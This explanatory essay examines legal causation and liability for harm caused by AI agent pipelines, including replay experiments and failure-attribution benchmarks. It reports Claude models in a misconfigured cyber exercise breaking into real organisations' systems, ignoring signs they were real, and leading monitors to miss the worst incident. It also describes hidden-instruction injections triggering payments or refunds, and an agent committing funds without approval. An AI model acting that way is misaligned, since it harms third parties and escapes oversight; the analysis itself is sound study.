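Abrams would start from the harm and work backwards, stopping at the first person who is fully responsible for it. In a case from 1773, Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two people threw it on in turn, and it exploded in Scott's face. Abrams says the search passes over the two people who threw it on and ends with Shepherd. On this approach, it would also pass over a pharmacist who took proper care, but would stop at one who meant to harm the baby. If the last person was merely careless, Abrams thinks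 the search might or might not continue.

A pharmacist who knows about the error but only wants to go home falls between malice and carelessness. According to the California notes, even reckless conduct is not a superseding cause if it is a normal response to the situation, but this conduct does not seem normal. Under the Third Restatement, the answer depends on how a court describes the risk of skipping the tests. The harm is within the risk if the court describes it as a wrong weight leading to an overdose, but outside it if the court describes it as a wrong weight going unnoticed, because the pharmacist noticed. The developer has a reasonable chance of escaping liability in this case, but probably not in the others. The hospital does not have that chance, because an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in doing their jobs.

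### Why a failed inspection seldom excuses anyone

Under section 452 of the Second Restatement, a third person's failure to prevent harm threatened by the defendant's carelessness is not a superseding cause. The developer may object that an approval is an act, since the pipeline would have stopped without it. The claimant can answer that the approver's fault was a failure to read. This dispute rarely matters for an unread approval, because section 447 leads to the same result if the approver's carelessness was predictable.

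The rule especially suits the vendor of the checking tool. Hospitals buy such tools partly because pharmacists miss things. If a pharmacist's failure to catch a bad order relieved the vendor of liability, the vendor's duty would mean almost nothing, as Abrams argues about duties to prevent harm in general. The rule also avoids a practical problem with the approach some American courts once took, which held only the last wrongdoer liable. Under that approach, a company could protect itself by putting one overworked reviewer at the end of every pipeline, and the victim would have to sue the person least able to pay.

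Section 452 has an exception for cases where the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to someone else, for instance because a long time has passed. Suppose the tool vendor tells the hospital in January that the dosage table is out of date and offers a free update, but the hospital ignores the message until June. The vendor could plausibly argue that preventing the overdose had become the hospital's job. A line in the manual telling users to review every output should carry much less weight, because it doesn't identify any particular danger and the vendor may know that users ignore it.

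### Outsiders who misuse a system

Deliberate misuse is more likely to cut off liability than a careless approval. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI developers with knife manufacturers, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). A manufacturer presumably knows that some people will use its knives to commit crimes, but it is not generally liable, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. In the Taskforce's view, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable.

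The comparison works better for a general text model that a fraudster uses to write letters than for an agent that an outsider tricks. Suppose someone hides an instruction in an invoice, and a company's payment agent follows it and sends money to the wrong account. If the agent's vendor was careless because it did nothing to guard against hidden instructions, the outsider's crime is what the vendor should have prevented. American law is fairly clear on this situation. Under sections 448 and 449 of the Second Restatement, as Open Casebook summarises them, a crime is not a superseding cause if its likelihood was the reason the defendant's conduct was negligent. Abrams gives the example of a driver who leaves the keys in the ignition, after which a thief steals the car. An English court could reach the same result through the Taskforce's exception for misuse that the defendant should have prevented.

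### When the AI itself seems to intervene

A developer might also claim that the AI's own behaviour broke the chain of causation. According to *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, some writers have suggested that a learning system could become so unpredictable that its actions would count as a superseding cause. But nobody can sue the AI, and *Legal Causation and AI* warns that if an AI system could be an intervening agent, using one would help defendants avoid liability.

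In its draft statement, the Taskforce compared AI behaviour with an act of God, an extreme natural event that can eclipse the defendant's wrongdoing. It thought courts would be slow to treat AI behaviour the same way, partly because they prefer to find some legal person liable (HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*). The final statement compares autonomous AI with a child. Mandagere explains that a child's act usually doesn't break the chain of causation, even when it is deliberate.

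The Taskforce concludes that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage and adds that much will depend on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy and the supervision it received or should have received. A court assessing a sign-off would therefore consider the review that should have taken place as well as the approval recorded in the trace.

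A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers and users of AI from blaming the system's autonomy. They can still dispute foreseeability and blame other people, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026).

The statute therefore has a fairly narrow effect on the dosing example. The developer cannot blame the extraction model, but it can still blame the pharmacist, because the ban does not cover humans. It can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the misreading. That argument is hard to separate from the forbidden one, because a developer who says that an agent did something unforeseeable will inevitably describe what the agent did by itself. Perhaps a court would let the developer show what kinds of failure a careful company could have anticipated, but not argue that the system's independence excuses the developer.

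### How much detail must be foreseeable?

Foreseeability can depend on how someone describes the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, predicts that claimants will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will emphasise the particular chain of events. The baby's parents would say a model that misreads weights may cause an overdose. The developer would say nobody could have foreseen a faint decimal point, an out-of-date table and a tired pharmacist clearing orders in four seconds, all on the same night.

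Almost any accident looks unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail. Suppose a pipeline can fail in 500 different ways, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of affecting a given order. A developer can truthfully call each of them a freak event. But if the failures don't overlap, about 1 order in 200 will go wrong, and a hospital that processes 1,000 orders a day should expect about five failures a day. Long pipelines have more ways to fail, so a test that requires someone to foresee the exact path would favor developers who build more complex pipelines.

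Abungu reports that American courts usually ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, though claims sometimes fail because the chain of events was unexpected. The California notes similarly require only the general character of the event to be foreseeable. Abungu is more worried about duty, because many state courts ask at that earlier stage whether the particular injury was foreseeable, and a judge can end the case there. Abungu proposes that courts accept, as a general category, the risk that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse, and that juries limit liability through proximate cause.

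The justification is that much of AI's unpredictability results from what Abungu calls abstraction choices, such as a developer's decision to favour accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. It would then be unfair to let the developer rely on that unpredictability as a defence. The argument is persuasive where a more predictable design was available. It is weaker where nobody knows how to build one that can perform the task, though a claimant could still argue that the developer should not have sold the system for that use.

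### A misconfigured test

Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 show how these arguments might apply to real agents. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional target. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models got into the systems of real organisations.

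Anthropic gave its first account of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), when it thought they were closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued their task recklessly. In a simulation of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

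The misconfiguration was a but-for cause, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The models' conduct was probably another, because a model that recognised the real systems and stopped would have done less damage or none. If an affected organisation sued the partner, the partner's argument that the models' decisions broke the chain of causation should fail, because a hacking exercise is isolated to stop it from reaching real computers. Anthropic might argue that the misconfiguration broke the chain because it came after the models were trained. But a developer that tests models for hacking ability can foresee that isolation may fail, and Anthropic itself writes that Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail".

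Anthropic also tested automated monitors on the records of three incidents. The monitors designed to spot sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Human reviewers could be misled in the same way if they see only an agent's own account of its work, like the pharmacist whose screen omits the baby's age.

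### What the user agreed to

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a different way to decide who should answer for an agent's act. A court would look through the log of the interaction for the point where the agent departed from the task that the user had authorised. Yao distinguishes three situations:

- **Pure tool use:** a person controls each step, so ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
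- **Joint planning:** either a person sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the agent proposes a plan and a person carries it out. Yao compares these with the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.
- **Autonomous drift:** the agent changes its intermediate goals or starts using tools without checking with the user. The comparison here is with an employee who abandons the job for some private purpose, and with strict product liability.

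Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the outreach, but nobody had shown him the payment. Yao also discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Yao attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers.

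The framework works very well when an agent never asks for approval, but less well when a person approves without reading. Suppose the Davos payment had been the nineteenth of thirty requests on the man's phone, and he had approved them all. The log would contain a confirmation, but he would have known no more about the payment than he did while asleep. A court using Yao's method would need to know what the request said and how long he spent on it.

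Sometimes the person who approves an agent's action also suffers the loss. Pinsent Masons reports that the Taskforce would apply contributory negligence, which reduces damages when claimants are partly at fault, for instance because they failed to intervene when errors first emerged. It can reduce a developer's liability but never remove it. This seems a much better way to treat an unread approval than letting it defeat the claim.

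### Whom people see as the cause

Whether an act is a *superseding cause* is partly a matter of judgment, so it helps to know how people judge causal chains that include AI. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 participants judged a case in which an AI hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. On average, they rated the AI's causal contribution to the losses at 80.4 out of 100 and the user's at 42.2. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

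| What the AI decided | Average rating of the AI as a cause | Average rating of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user told it to hack the accounts | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The means only | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| Both the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Although the AI acted last in every version, participants saw whoever had chosen to hack the accounts as more of a cause. By that reasoning, a pharmacist with four seconds per order might seem less of a cause than the hospital that set the pace. But when the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants consistently saw the person as more of a cause. Pharmacists also act on a machine's proposal, so people might see them as more of a cause than the machine.

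In another version, participants rated the developer as highly causal, which lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. But all the experiments involved a deliberate crime, and none tested how people judge someone who carelessly approves something. The participants also answered an online questionnaire, without a judge's instructions or opposing lawyers.

Knobe and Shapiro's *Proximate Cause Explained* argues that courts' decisions about proximate cause are often deeply normative, but rejects the legal realists' view that no distinct doctrine exists. Its explanation is that people more readily see an act as a cause if it is abnormal, meaning either unusual or wrong, and that an abnormal later act makes an earlier one seem less important. Approving something without reading it is wrong but may be very common. Jurors who focus on the wrongness may therefore excuse the developer, while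 those who focus on how often it happens probably won't. California's preference for predictability avoids some of this confusion if the judge explains it to the jury.

### A sign-off that almost never refuses

A reviewer who approves almost everything may still be reading carefully. Suppose two pharmacists each receive 10,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerously wrong. One reads carefully and refuses 15 orders, all of them dangerous. The other reads nothing and refuses 15 at random, which would catch 0.03 dangerous orders on average. Both approve 99.85 per cent. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know how many of the wrong orders each refuses. It can measure this by adding fake orders with known errors and making sure that none reaches a patient.

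Neither pharmacist's approval should normally relieve the developer of liability. The careless pharmacist adds no protection, so treating that approval as a superseding cause would let companies avoid liability by having someone click a button. Careful review greatly reduces the number of overdoses but still misses five dangerous orders, and any developer should expect some misses. A reviewer with the authority, training and information that Colorado's definition of human review requires may deserve more blame for a careless mistake, and a court can account for that when it divides responsibility. In 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and an inattentive driver.

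A vendor has a fair complaint if it sold its software to draft orders for pharmacists to check, and the hospital then cut the checking time from two minutes to four seconds. The intervening act is then the hospital's staffing decision, and the pharmacist's click results from it. That decision might be unusual enough to relieve the vendor of responsibility if the vendor had no way to know about it and two minutes would have been enough to catch most errors. But many vendors can see how their customers use the software, and a vendor whose logs show pharmacists approving orders in four seconds can hardly claim it had no reason to expect an unread approval.

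## Testing a step's effect by re-running the pipeline

A log can show that a pharmacist approved an order in four seconds, but not what would have happened if the developer had tested the extraction model. Unlike a road accident, a pipeline can be re-run to find out. An expert restores its recorded state, changes one thing and runs it on from there, which engineers call a replay. A language model may answer differently each time, so one replay proves little and the expert needs many. Together they give the rate at which an outcome occurs, and a court still has to decide what that rate means for the one baby in the case.

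### From error rates to one overdose

Suppose that harm occurs in 3 of every 1,000 runs with the untested extraction model and in 1 of every 1,000 runs with a tested one. The relative risk, or RR, is 3. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the term "probability of necessity" for the chance that a harm would not have happened without some conduct, given that both the conduct and the harm did happen. Under certain assumptions,

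probability of necessity = 1 − 1/RR.

Here that comes to 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Testing would have saved two of every three babies who suffered an overdose, so a claimant with no other evidence meets the civil standard. If the untested model causes harm in only 1.8 runs per 1,000, the figure is 1 − 1/1.8, or about 0.44, and the claim fails. The figure exceeds 0.5 only when the RR is above 2, which is why the Texas Supreme Court looked for a doubling of the risk in its asbestos case.

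The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The two sets of runs are comparable. An experimenter can make sure of this by giving both models the same records.
- Care never causes a harm that carelessness would have avoided.
- Nothing known about this case sets it apart from the average.

The second assumption is doubtful for language models because retraining a model to fix some mistakes can introduce others. In both columns below, the untested model misreads 18 of 10,000 records and the tested model misreads 10, and every misreading leads to an overdose.

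| | Testing only removes errors | Testing also adds some |
|---|---|---|
| Records that both models misread | 10 | 6 |
| Records that only the untested model misreads | 8 | 12 |
| Records that only the tested model misreads | 0 | 4 |
| Share of the 18 overdoses that testing would have prevented | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The relative risk is 1.8 in both columns, but in the second, testing would have saved two-thirds of the babies who were harmed. Four other babies would have been harmed instead, but that doesn't defeat the claims of the twelve who would have been saved. If the runs are comparable but the second assumption fails, 1 − 1/RR is only a minimum. A result of 0.44 therefore means that averages alone haven't proved the claim, not that testing would probably have made no difference.

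### What the trace adds

The trace contains the baby's actual record, so an expert can run a tested model on it. Suppose first that each model always reads the same record in the same way. In the left-hand column, replays would identify the 8 babies whom testing would have saved, and their claims would succeed. With averages alone, all 18 claims would fail. Replays can also help developers. When the rates are 3 and 1 per 1,000, a developer judged on averages would pay for all three overdoses, but replays would show that it caused only two.

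Focusing on one record also takes far fewer runs. If two separate batches of 10,000 runs produce 18 and 10 overdoses, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk is about 0.8 to 3.9, so they don't even show that testing helps. But if a tested model reads the baby's record correctly in 80 of 100 runs, the interval for its success rate is about 71 to 87 per cent, well above half.

Randomness makes this harder. Suppose the untested model misreads the baby's record in 5 runs out of 10, and a tested model misreads it in 3 out of 10. There are two ways to calculate whether testing would have prevented the overdose:

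- If the tested model's answer would have been a fresh draw, it had a 70 per cent chance of being right, and the claimant wins.
- If bad luck carries over, so that the tested model errs only on occasions when the untested one would have erred too, the formula applies. The relative risk is 5/3, the probability of necessity is 0.4, and the claimant loses.

No experiment can settle which is right, because nobody can observe the same run under both models. The fresh draw is closer to the question courts ask, which is whether careful conduct would probably have avoided the injury. But it has an awkward consequence for rare errors that even a carefully tested model makes. Suppose an untested model misreads 1.1 records in 1,000, and a tested model misreads 1 in 1,000. Over a million orders, the untested model would cause about 1,100 overdoses, compared with 1,000 for the tested one. Each of the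 1,100 claimants could argue that a fresh draw would almost certainly have been correct, so the developer would pay for all 1,100 overdoses even though its carelessness had added only 100.

The formula seems fairer in that situation, since liability then depends on how much harm the carelessness added. The two calculations give almost the same result when the untested model nearly always misreads the record. If it misreads the record 10 times in 10 and a tested model does so 3 times in 10, both calculations give 70 per cent. It is therefore worth replaying both models on the baby's record.

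### Asking a model to read the trace

Replays can be expensive, and much of the research on failed agent runs uses a cheaper method, in which a language model reads the trace and names the faulty step. Who&When, an influential early benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs with the decisive error marked. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best method at first found the right step only about 14 per cent of the time. By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reached 52.7 per cent. Its method maps which steps used the output of which others, then follows suspicious steps back to their source.

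Models do much better on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. Researchers produced 12,326 failed runs for it by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error, so they knew which step was at fault. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues found that models given simple prompts identified the exact step in 64 to 72 per cent of cases, and their own method did so in up to 80.3 per cent. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports 88.5 per cent on the benchmark for a system trained on labelled failures.

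Results are much worse on TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models complete traces. Their best method without replays identified the right component 65.9 per cent of the time but the right step only 30.3 per cent. Step accuracy rose to 33.3 per cent when the method could also re-run the system from suspected steps. Leaving out the inputs to each step and the description of the system had a larger effect, reducing step accuracy to about 17 per cent. A hospital that wants to find out what went wrong should therefore record what each model received as well as what it produced.

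Part of the gap between the benchmarks may come from clues that the inserted errors leave behind. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. They trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time, and it found 95 to 100 per cent of the faulty steps. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stops at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs, so anyone could find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning. Judges trained on this system scored almost perfectly, but adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered their scores by 31 to 99 percentage points, compared with at most 9 points for untrained judges.

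Xu and Gao did not audit the two highest-scoring methods. Those methods may well succeed through real analysis, but a benchmark score alone can't show that. Lawsuits are also usually about errors that nobody inserted, and on another benchmark, a similar word-based classifier found 65.7 per cent of inserted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones.

### Re-running from every step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked whether runs go wrong at the steps that judges name. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent, restored each run at many points, and let the agent continue repeatedly from each one. The share of continuations that succeeded gave the agent's chance of success at that point. If a step ruined the run, the chance should drop there.

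Four leading language models, used as judges, had marked the first mistake in the same runs. For 66 per cent of their labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step. The models identified the step with the biggest drop in only 7 of their 188 answers. The two newest judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human annotator did only a little better, with no drop in the chance of success at 5 of the 10 labels tested. The judges often chose the step where the agent wrote down or acted on a wrong idea, but the damage typically came earlier, when the agent adopted the idea while reading files.

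In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Measuring each run took an average of 331 continuations, yet in simulations the procedure identified the exact step that did the most damage only 28 per cent of the time. For many failures, asking which step was the cause may therefore not produce a useful answer.

The difficulty of identifying the exact step where a run went wrong is a bigger problem for engineers than for courts. If one vendor's model gradually goes wrong over 30 steps, a court can consider the vendor's conduct as a whole without choosing one step. An expert can re-run the pipeline with a properly tested model from the start and count how often it succeeds. The exact step matters more when different firms supplied different steps, or when a court needs to know whether a reviewer could still have corrected the run.

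### Replacing one step

An engineer can also replace a suspicious step instead of continuing a run from each point. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model to propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run and work out what would follow from each. A step scores 1 if at least one correction turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. On four benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming and web research, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs.

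A score of 1 shows only that a better step was available, and a claimant has to prove much more than that. In the overdose example, the dosing model multiplied correctly, but replacing its answer with 84 mg would have saved the baby. Its step would therefore probably score 1, along with that of the model that misread the weight. Taking the best of three attempts also inflates weak evidence. If each proposed correction has an independent 30 per cent chance of preventing the harm, the chance that at least one of the three works is 66 per cent. A court would want the 30 per cent figure, if the corrections represent what a careful developer would have done.

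The corrections may not show what a developer taking reasonable care could have done before the accident. The model that proposed them knew that the run had failed and had the correct answer for reference, and a developer would have had neither advantage. The researchers told the model not to use the answer directly, but when they withheld it, the repair rate on one set of difficult web searches fell by 21 percentage points.

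Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected code for programming tasks, but for web research they had a language model predict whether the corrected run would succeed. They manually checked 30 repairs on each of the two web benchmarks and confirmed roughly nine in ten. That is quite good for debugging, but a defendant could fairly object that nobody re-ran the web research tasks with the corrections.

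### Drawing the same step again

Shah treats a run as a structural model, like those of Halpern and Pearl, and offers five ways to intervene on a step. The basic one is to have the same AI model make the decision again. The earlier steps stay fixed and the later steps run many times, which gives a range of outcomes with confidence intervals.

In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. A support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so redrawing that step changes nothing. Redrawing an earlier step, such as looking up the order, may seem to help, but only because the agent then gets another chance to make the decision. Shah's rule is therefore to pick the latest step where a redraw still makes a measurable difference, which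 here is the decision to refund.

The method found the right steps in small artificial models whose answers Shah had built in. That is a sensible first check, but it doesn't tell us how the method performs on real failures. (Shah also offers a way to share responsibility between steps that cause harm only together, which bears on how to divide damages.)

Redrawing from the same model does not measure the effect of negligence. If the untested extraction model misreads the baby's record every time, redrawing changes nothing, so the method shows no effect despite the fault. If a carefully built model makes a one-in-a-thousand mistake, redrawing will almost always fix it, and the method will identify that step even though nobody was at fault. Another of Shah's interventions, which swaps in a different model from a given step onwards, is more useful for a negligence claim. An expert could use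 it to replace the untested model with a tested one and measure how often the baby escapes harm.

### How the engineers' questions differ from the law's

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition behind Who&When. To test a step, an evaluator replaces it with a feasible correct one, keeps everything before it fixed and re-runs everything after it. The decisive error is the earliest step for which this turns failure into success. The table applies this and competing definitions to the overdose, assuming that the pharmacist approves every order without reading it.

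| Approach | Question | Answer for the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | What is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure? | The misreading |
| TraceElephant | When did failure become inevitable, given that later checkers had a duty to catch earlier mistakes? | The pharmacist's approval |
| CausalFlow | Would any proposed replacement for this step have prevented the failure? | Probably yes for every step |
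| Causal Agent Replay, redrawing | What is the latest step at which another attempt might have prevented the failure? | The misreading if the model sometimes reads the record correctly, otherwise none |
| Negligence | Would careful conduct by this defendant probably have prevented the harm? | A separate answer for each defendant |

Two respectable benchmarks therefore point to opposite ends of the same pipeline. Chen and colleagues choose the last checker because an upstream mistake is still recoverable until the checker misses it. Their definition would be a poor guide to the law, since a failed inspection seldom relieves the person who created the danger of liability. Choosing one step makes sense for the researchers' purpose, which is to help developers decide what to repair.

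A harm can have several but-for causes, so courts have no reason to choose only the earliest or the latest step. They also compare what happened with what would have happened under reasonable care, which usually requires less than a perfect correction. If a tested model would still have misread the baby's record 6 times in 10, the misreading is the decisive error under Who&When's definition, but the developer's failure to test the model is probably not a cause in law.

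The engineering methods and the but-for test can both miss errors that must be corrected together to change the outcome. In the voting variant, where three models all read 84 kg, correcting any one reading changes nothing, so no misreading is a decisive error or gets a score of 1 from CausalFlow. An expert could correct two steps at a time, but a run with 30 steps has 435 pairs. Starting with the defendants' alleged failings and testing those together would be more practical, since there are probably far fewer of them.

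### Does the restored run match the original?

A replay is useful only if it begins from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that this is easy to get wrong. They took snapshots partway through 24 runs in a test environment where software tools fail at random. They used digital fingerprints to confirm that each restored copy was identical to its snapshot.

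When the researchers continued five copies of each snapshot using the same seed, the copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases. However, they did not always agree with the original run:

| | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies that disagreed with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies that differed from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
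| The same comparison after restoring the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots had left out how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. The original run was partway through the sequence, while every copy started again from the beginning, so all the copies made the same mistake. An expert who repeated the replay five times and got the same result each time could easily think it was accurate. When the copies share a seed, the mistake shows up only if someone compares them with the original run or with a separate reconstruction of it. (In an earlier test without a shared seed, the copies disagreed with one another in 17 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 22 of 24 at the higher one.)

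This experiment used no language model. A fixed script chose the actions and retried failed tools, and the final grades were the same in every case. The experiment didn't measure whether such differences would change what a model does. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the method, but it doesn't show that replays of AI agents usually give wrong answers. In the overdose example, a mismatch would matter if, say, a database lookup had timed out in the original run but worked in the replay.

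Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that researchers should first replay a run unchanged and report how often the replay matches the original. They say none of the earlier replay methods they examined reports this. Shen and colleagues compared each restored step with the record and discarded runs that didn't match. They could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs because some programs print different values each time. Discarding the mismatches makes the remaining results more trustworthy, but a claimant whose run is among the other 24 may have no usable replay.

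### Hosted models

Many firms rent models that run on another company's computers, and these may be impossible to replay exactly. Shah explains that a hosted model's output can vary even at its least random setting, because rounding differences depend on which other requests the computer is processing. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched.

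An expert can often manage without an exact match, because a tested model's success rate on the baby's record is enough, as long as the model and its settings are the same ones that the defendant would have used. Measuring that rate takes enough runs to separate the answer from chance. If the model reads the record correctly in 12 of 20 runs, the 95 per cent interval for its true rate is about 39 to 78 per cent, which leaves the case open. With 60 correct readings in 100 runs, the interval is about 50 to 69 per cent. (Under the civil standard, a court could accept weaker evidence than a scientist would, but it should know how weak the evidence is.)

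The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model since the accident. A replay on its successor shows what the successor does, so the claimant would need evidence that the two behave alike on similar records.

When a re-run departs from the original, the agent may ask for information that the log doesn't contain. For example, if the tested model asks for a clearer copy instead of guessing at a faint decimal point, someone has to decide what the hospital's system would have sent back. Tools that act on the outside world also have to be simulated, because a replay could otherwise give a patient another dose or send a second payment. Shah limits the method to simulated tools for this reason. The longer a replay relies on simulated responses, the more its result depends on the expert's assumptions.

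### People

Nobody can restore the pharmacist to the state of mind they were in that night. Showing them the same order again would prove almost nothing, since they now know it is dangerous.

Other pharmacists can sometimes take the original pharmacist's place in a re-run. If the claim is that the pharmacist should have read the order, an expert could ask 40 pharmacists to review a batch of orders with this one mixed in, giving them the same screen and a reasonable amount of time. If 34 refuse it, that is good evidence that a proper check would have caught the error. Participants may be more alert than usual, so the orders should look routine and the session should last long enough for people to get tired.

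This doesn't work when the question is about one person's habits. Suppose the claimant says that the checking tool should have raised a flag, and the tool vendor replies that this pharmacist ignored flags. Data on the other 40 pharmacists can't settle that, but the pharmacist's own history might, for example if the hospital's logs show that he or she had dismissed 95 of the last 100 flags within a second. A language model that imitates the pharmacist would need testing against the same history, which would usually be better evidence than the model's output.

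Similarly, in the hospital case, an expert can measure whether pharmacists catch more errors with two minutes per order than with four seconds, but not whether the managers would have hired more staff if the vendor had warned them.

### Whether a court would admit the results

An expert's replay helps a claimant only if the judge admits it. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that the evidence more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court suggested several things for judges to consider:

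- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for using it
- whether specialists generally accept it

Some states focus on whether a method is generally accepted. English judges have wide powers to restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires, but they often give a doubtful method less weight instead.

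A language model's opinion about which step failed would probably do poorly on the *Daubert* factors. The model's error rate varies enormously between benchmarks, and work by Shen and colleagues suggests that many of its answers don't identify a cause. Lawyers could still use the opinion to decide where to look. A replay would do better on the factors because the other side can repeat it and anyone can count the results.

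American courts generally admit an experiment that recreates an event only if its conditions were substantially similar to those of the event. The comparison that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend would be a natural way to show this similarity for an agent pipeline. An expert who can testify that the unchanged replay matched the original trace in 98 of 100 attempts could answer cross-examination much better than one who checked only that the files were identical. If the pipeline uses a hosted model, the expert could show that the unchanged pipeline makes the same kinds of error at about the same rates as it did before the accident.

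Judges should also ask how many experiments the expert ran. Suppose a tested model reads the baby's record correctly only 40 per cent of the time. A batch of ten runs still has about a 17 per cent chance of producing six or more correct readings. An expert who tries ten batches, perhaps with slightly different settings, has an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one such batch. Experts can guard against this by writing down the settings and the number of runs in advance, keeping every result, and giving the other side enough access to repeat the work. Shen and colleagues took a similar approach, fixing the agent's settings before the first run and choosing which failures to study before they saw any results.

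The tested model may be the hardest part of the experiment to defend, because the developer never built one. A corrected version released after the accident may be an unfair substitute, since its engineers may have known about the overdose and fixed exactly that mistake, which ordinary testing might have missed. American evidence law also generally prevents claimants from using later repairs to prove negligence, although judges may admit them for some other purposes. A fairer experiment would run the tests that the developer skipped, correct only the faults they reveal, and give the resulting model the baby's record. In most cases, only the developer could do this, so the claimant would need a court order. Both sides' experts should agree on the tests before anyone sees how the new model processes the weight.

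## Legal rules for causes that cannot be proved

An expert can't re-run a model that no longer exists or restore a state that nobody recorded. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant who can't prove causation loses, however careless the defendant was. Courts have made exceptions where the result seemed especially unfair, but most are narrow. From 9 December 2026, the EU will have broader exceptions for defective products, including software.

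### Two hunters

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet was equally likely to have come from either gun, so he couldn't prove his case against either man on the balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the hunters and held each liable for the whole injury because neither could show that the pellet wasn't his.

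To use this rule, a claimant generally has to sue everyone who might have caused the harm and prove that all of them were careless and that at least one caused it. If one of the hunters had fired with proper care, the rule would not have applied to the other.

### A drug with 200 makers

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It caused cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. Judith Sindell didn't know who had made the pills her mother took. About 200 companies had sold DES and she had sued only a few, so the actual maker might not have been in court. The Supreme Court of California let her recover damages from companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

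If a company sold 20 per cent of the DES and 1,000 daughters fell ill, it would pay a fifth of each judgment. That costs about as much as paying in full for the 200 daughters it probably harmed, so the mistakes in individual cases roughly cancel out. But this works only because all the pills followed the same formula and were equally dangerous. Extraction models differ in how often they misread a weight, so a developer's share of the hospital market is a poor measure of its share of the overdoses.

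### When an increased risk is enough

In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a man who cleaned brick kilns developed dermatitis. He couldn't avoid the dust at work, and his employer provided no showers, so he cycled home covered in it. No doctor could say that a shower would have prevented the disease. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the lack of showers had materially increased the risk.

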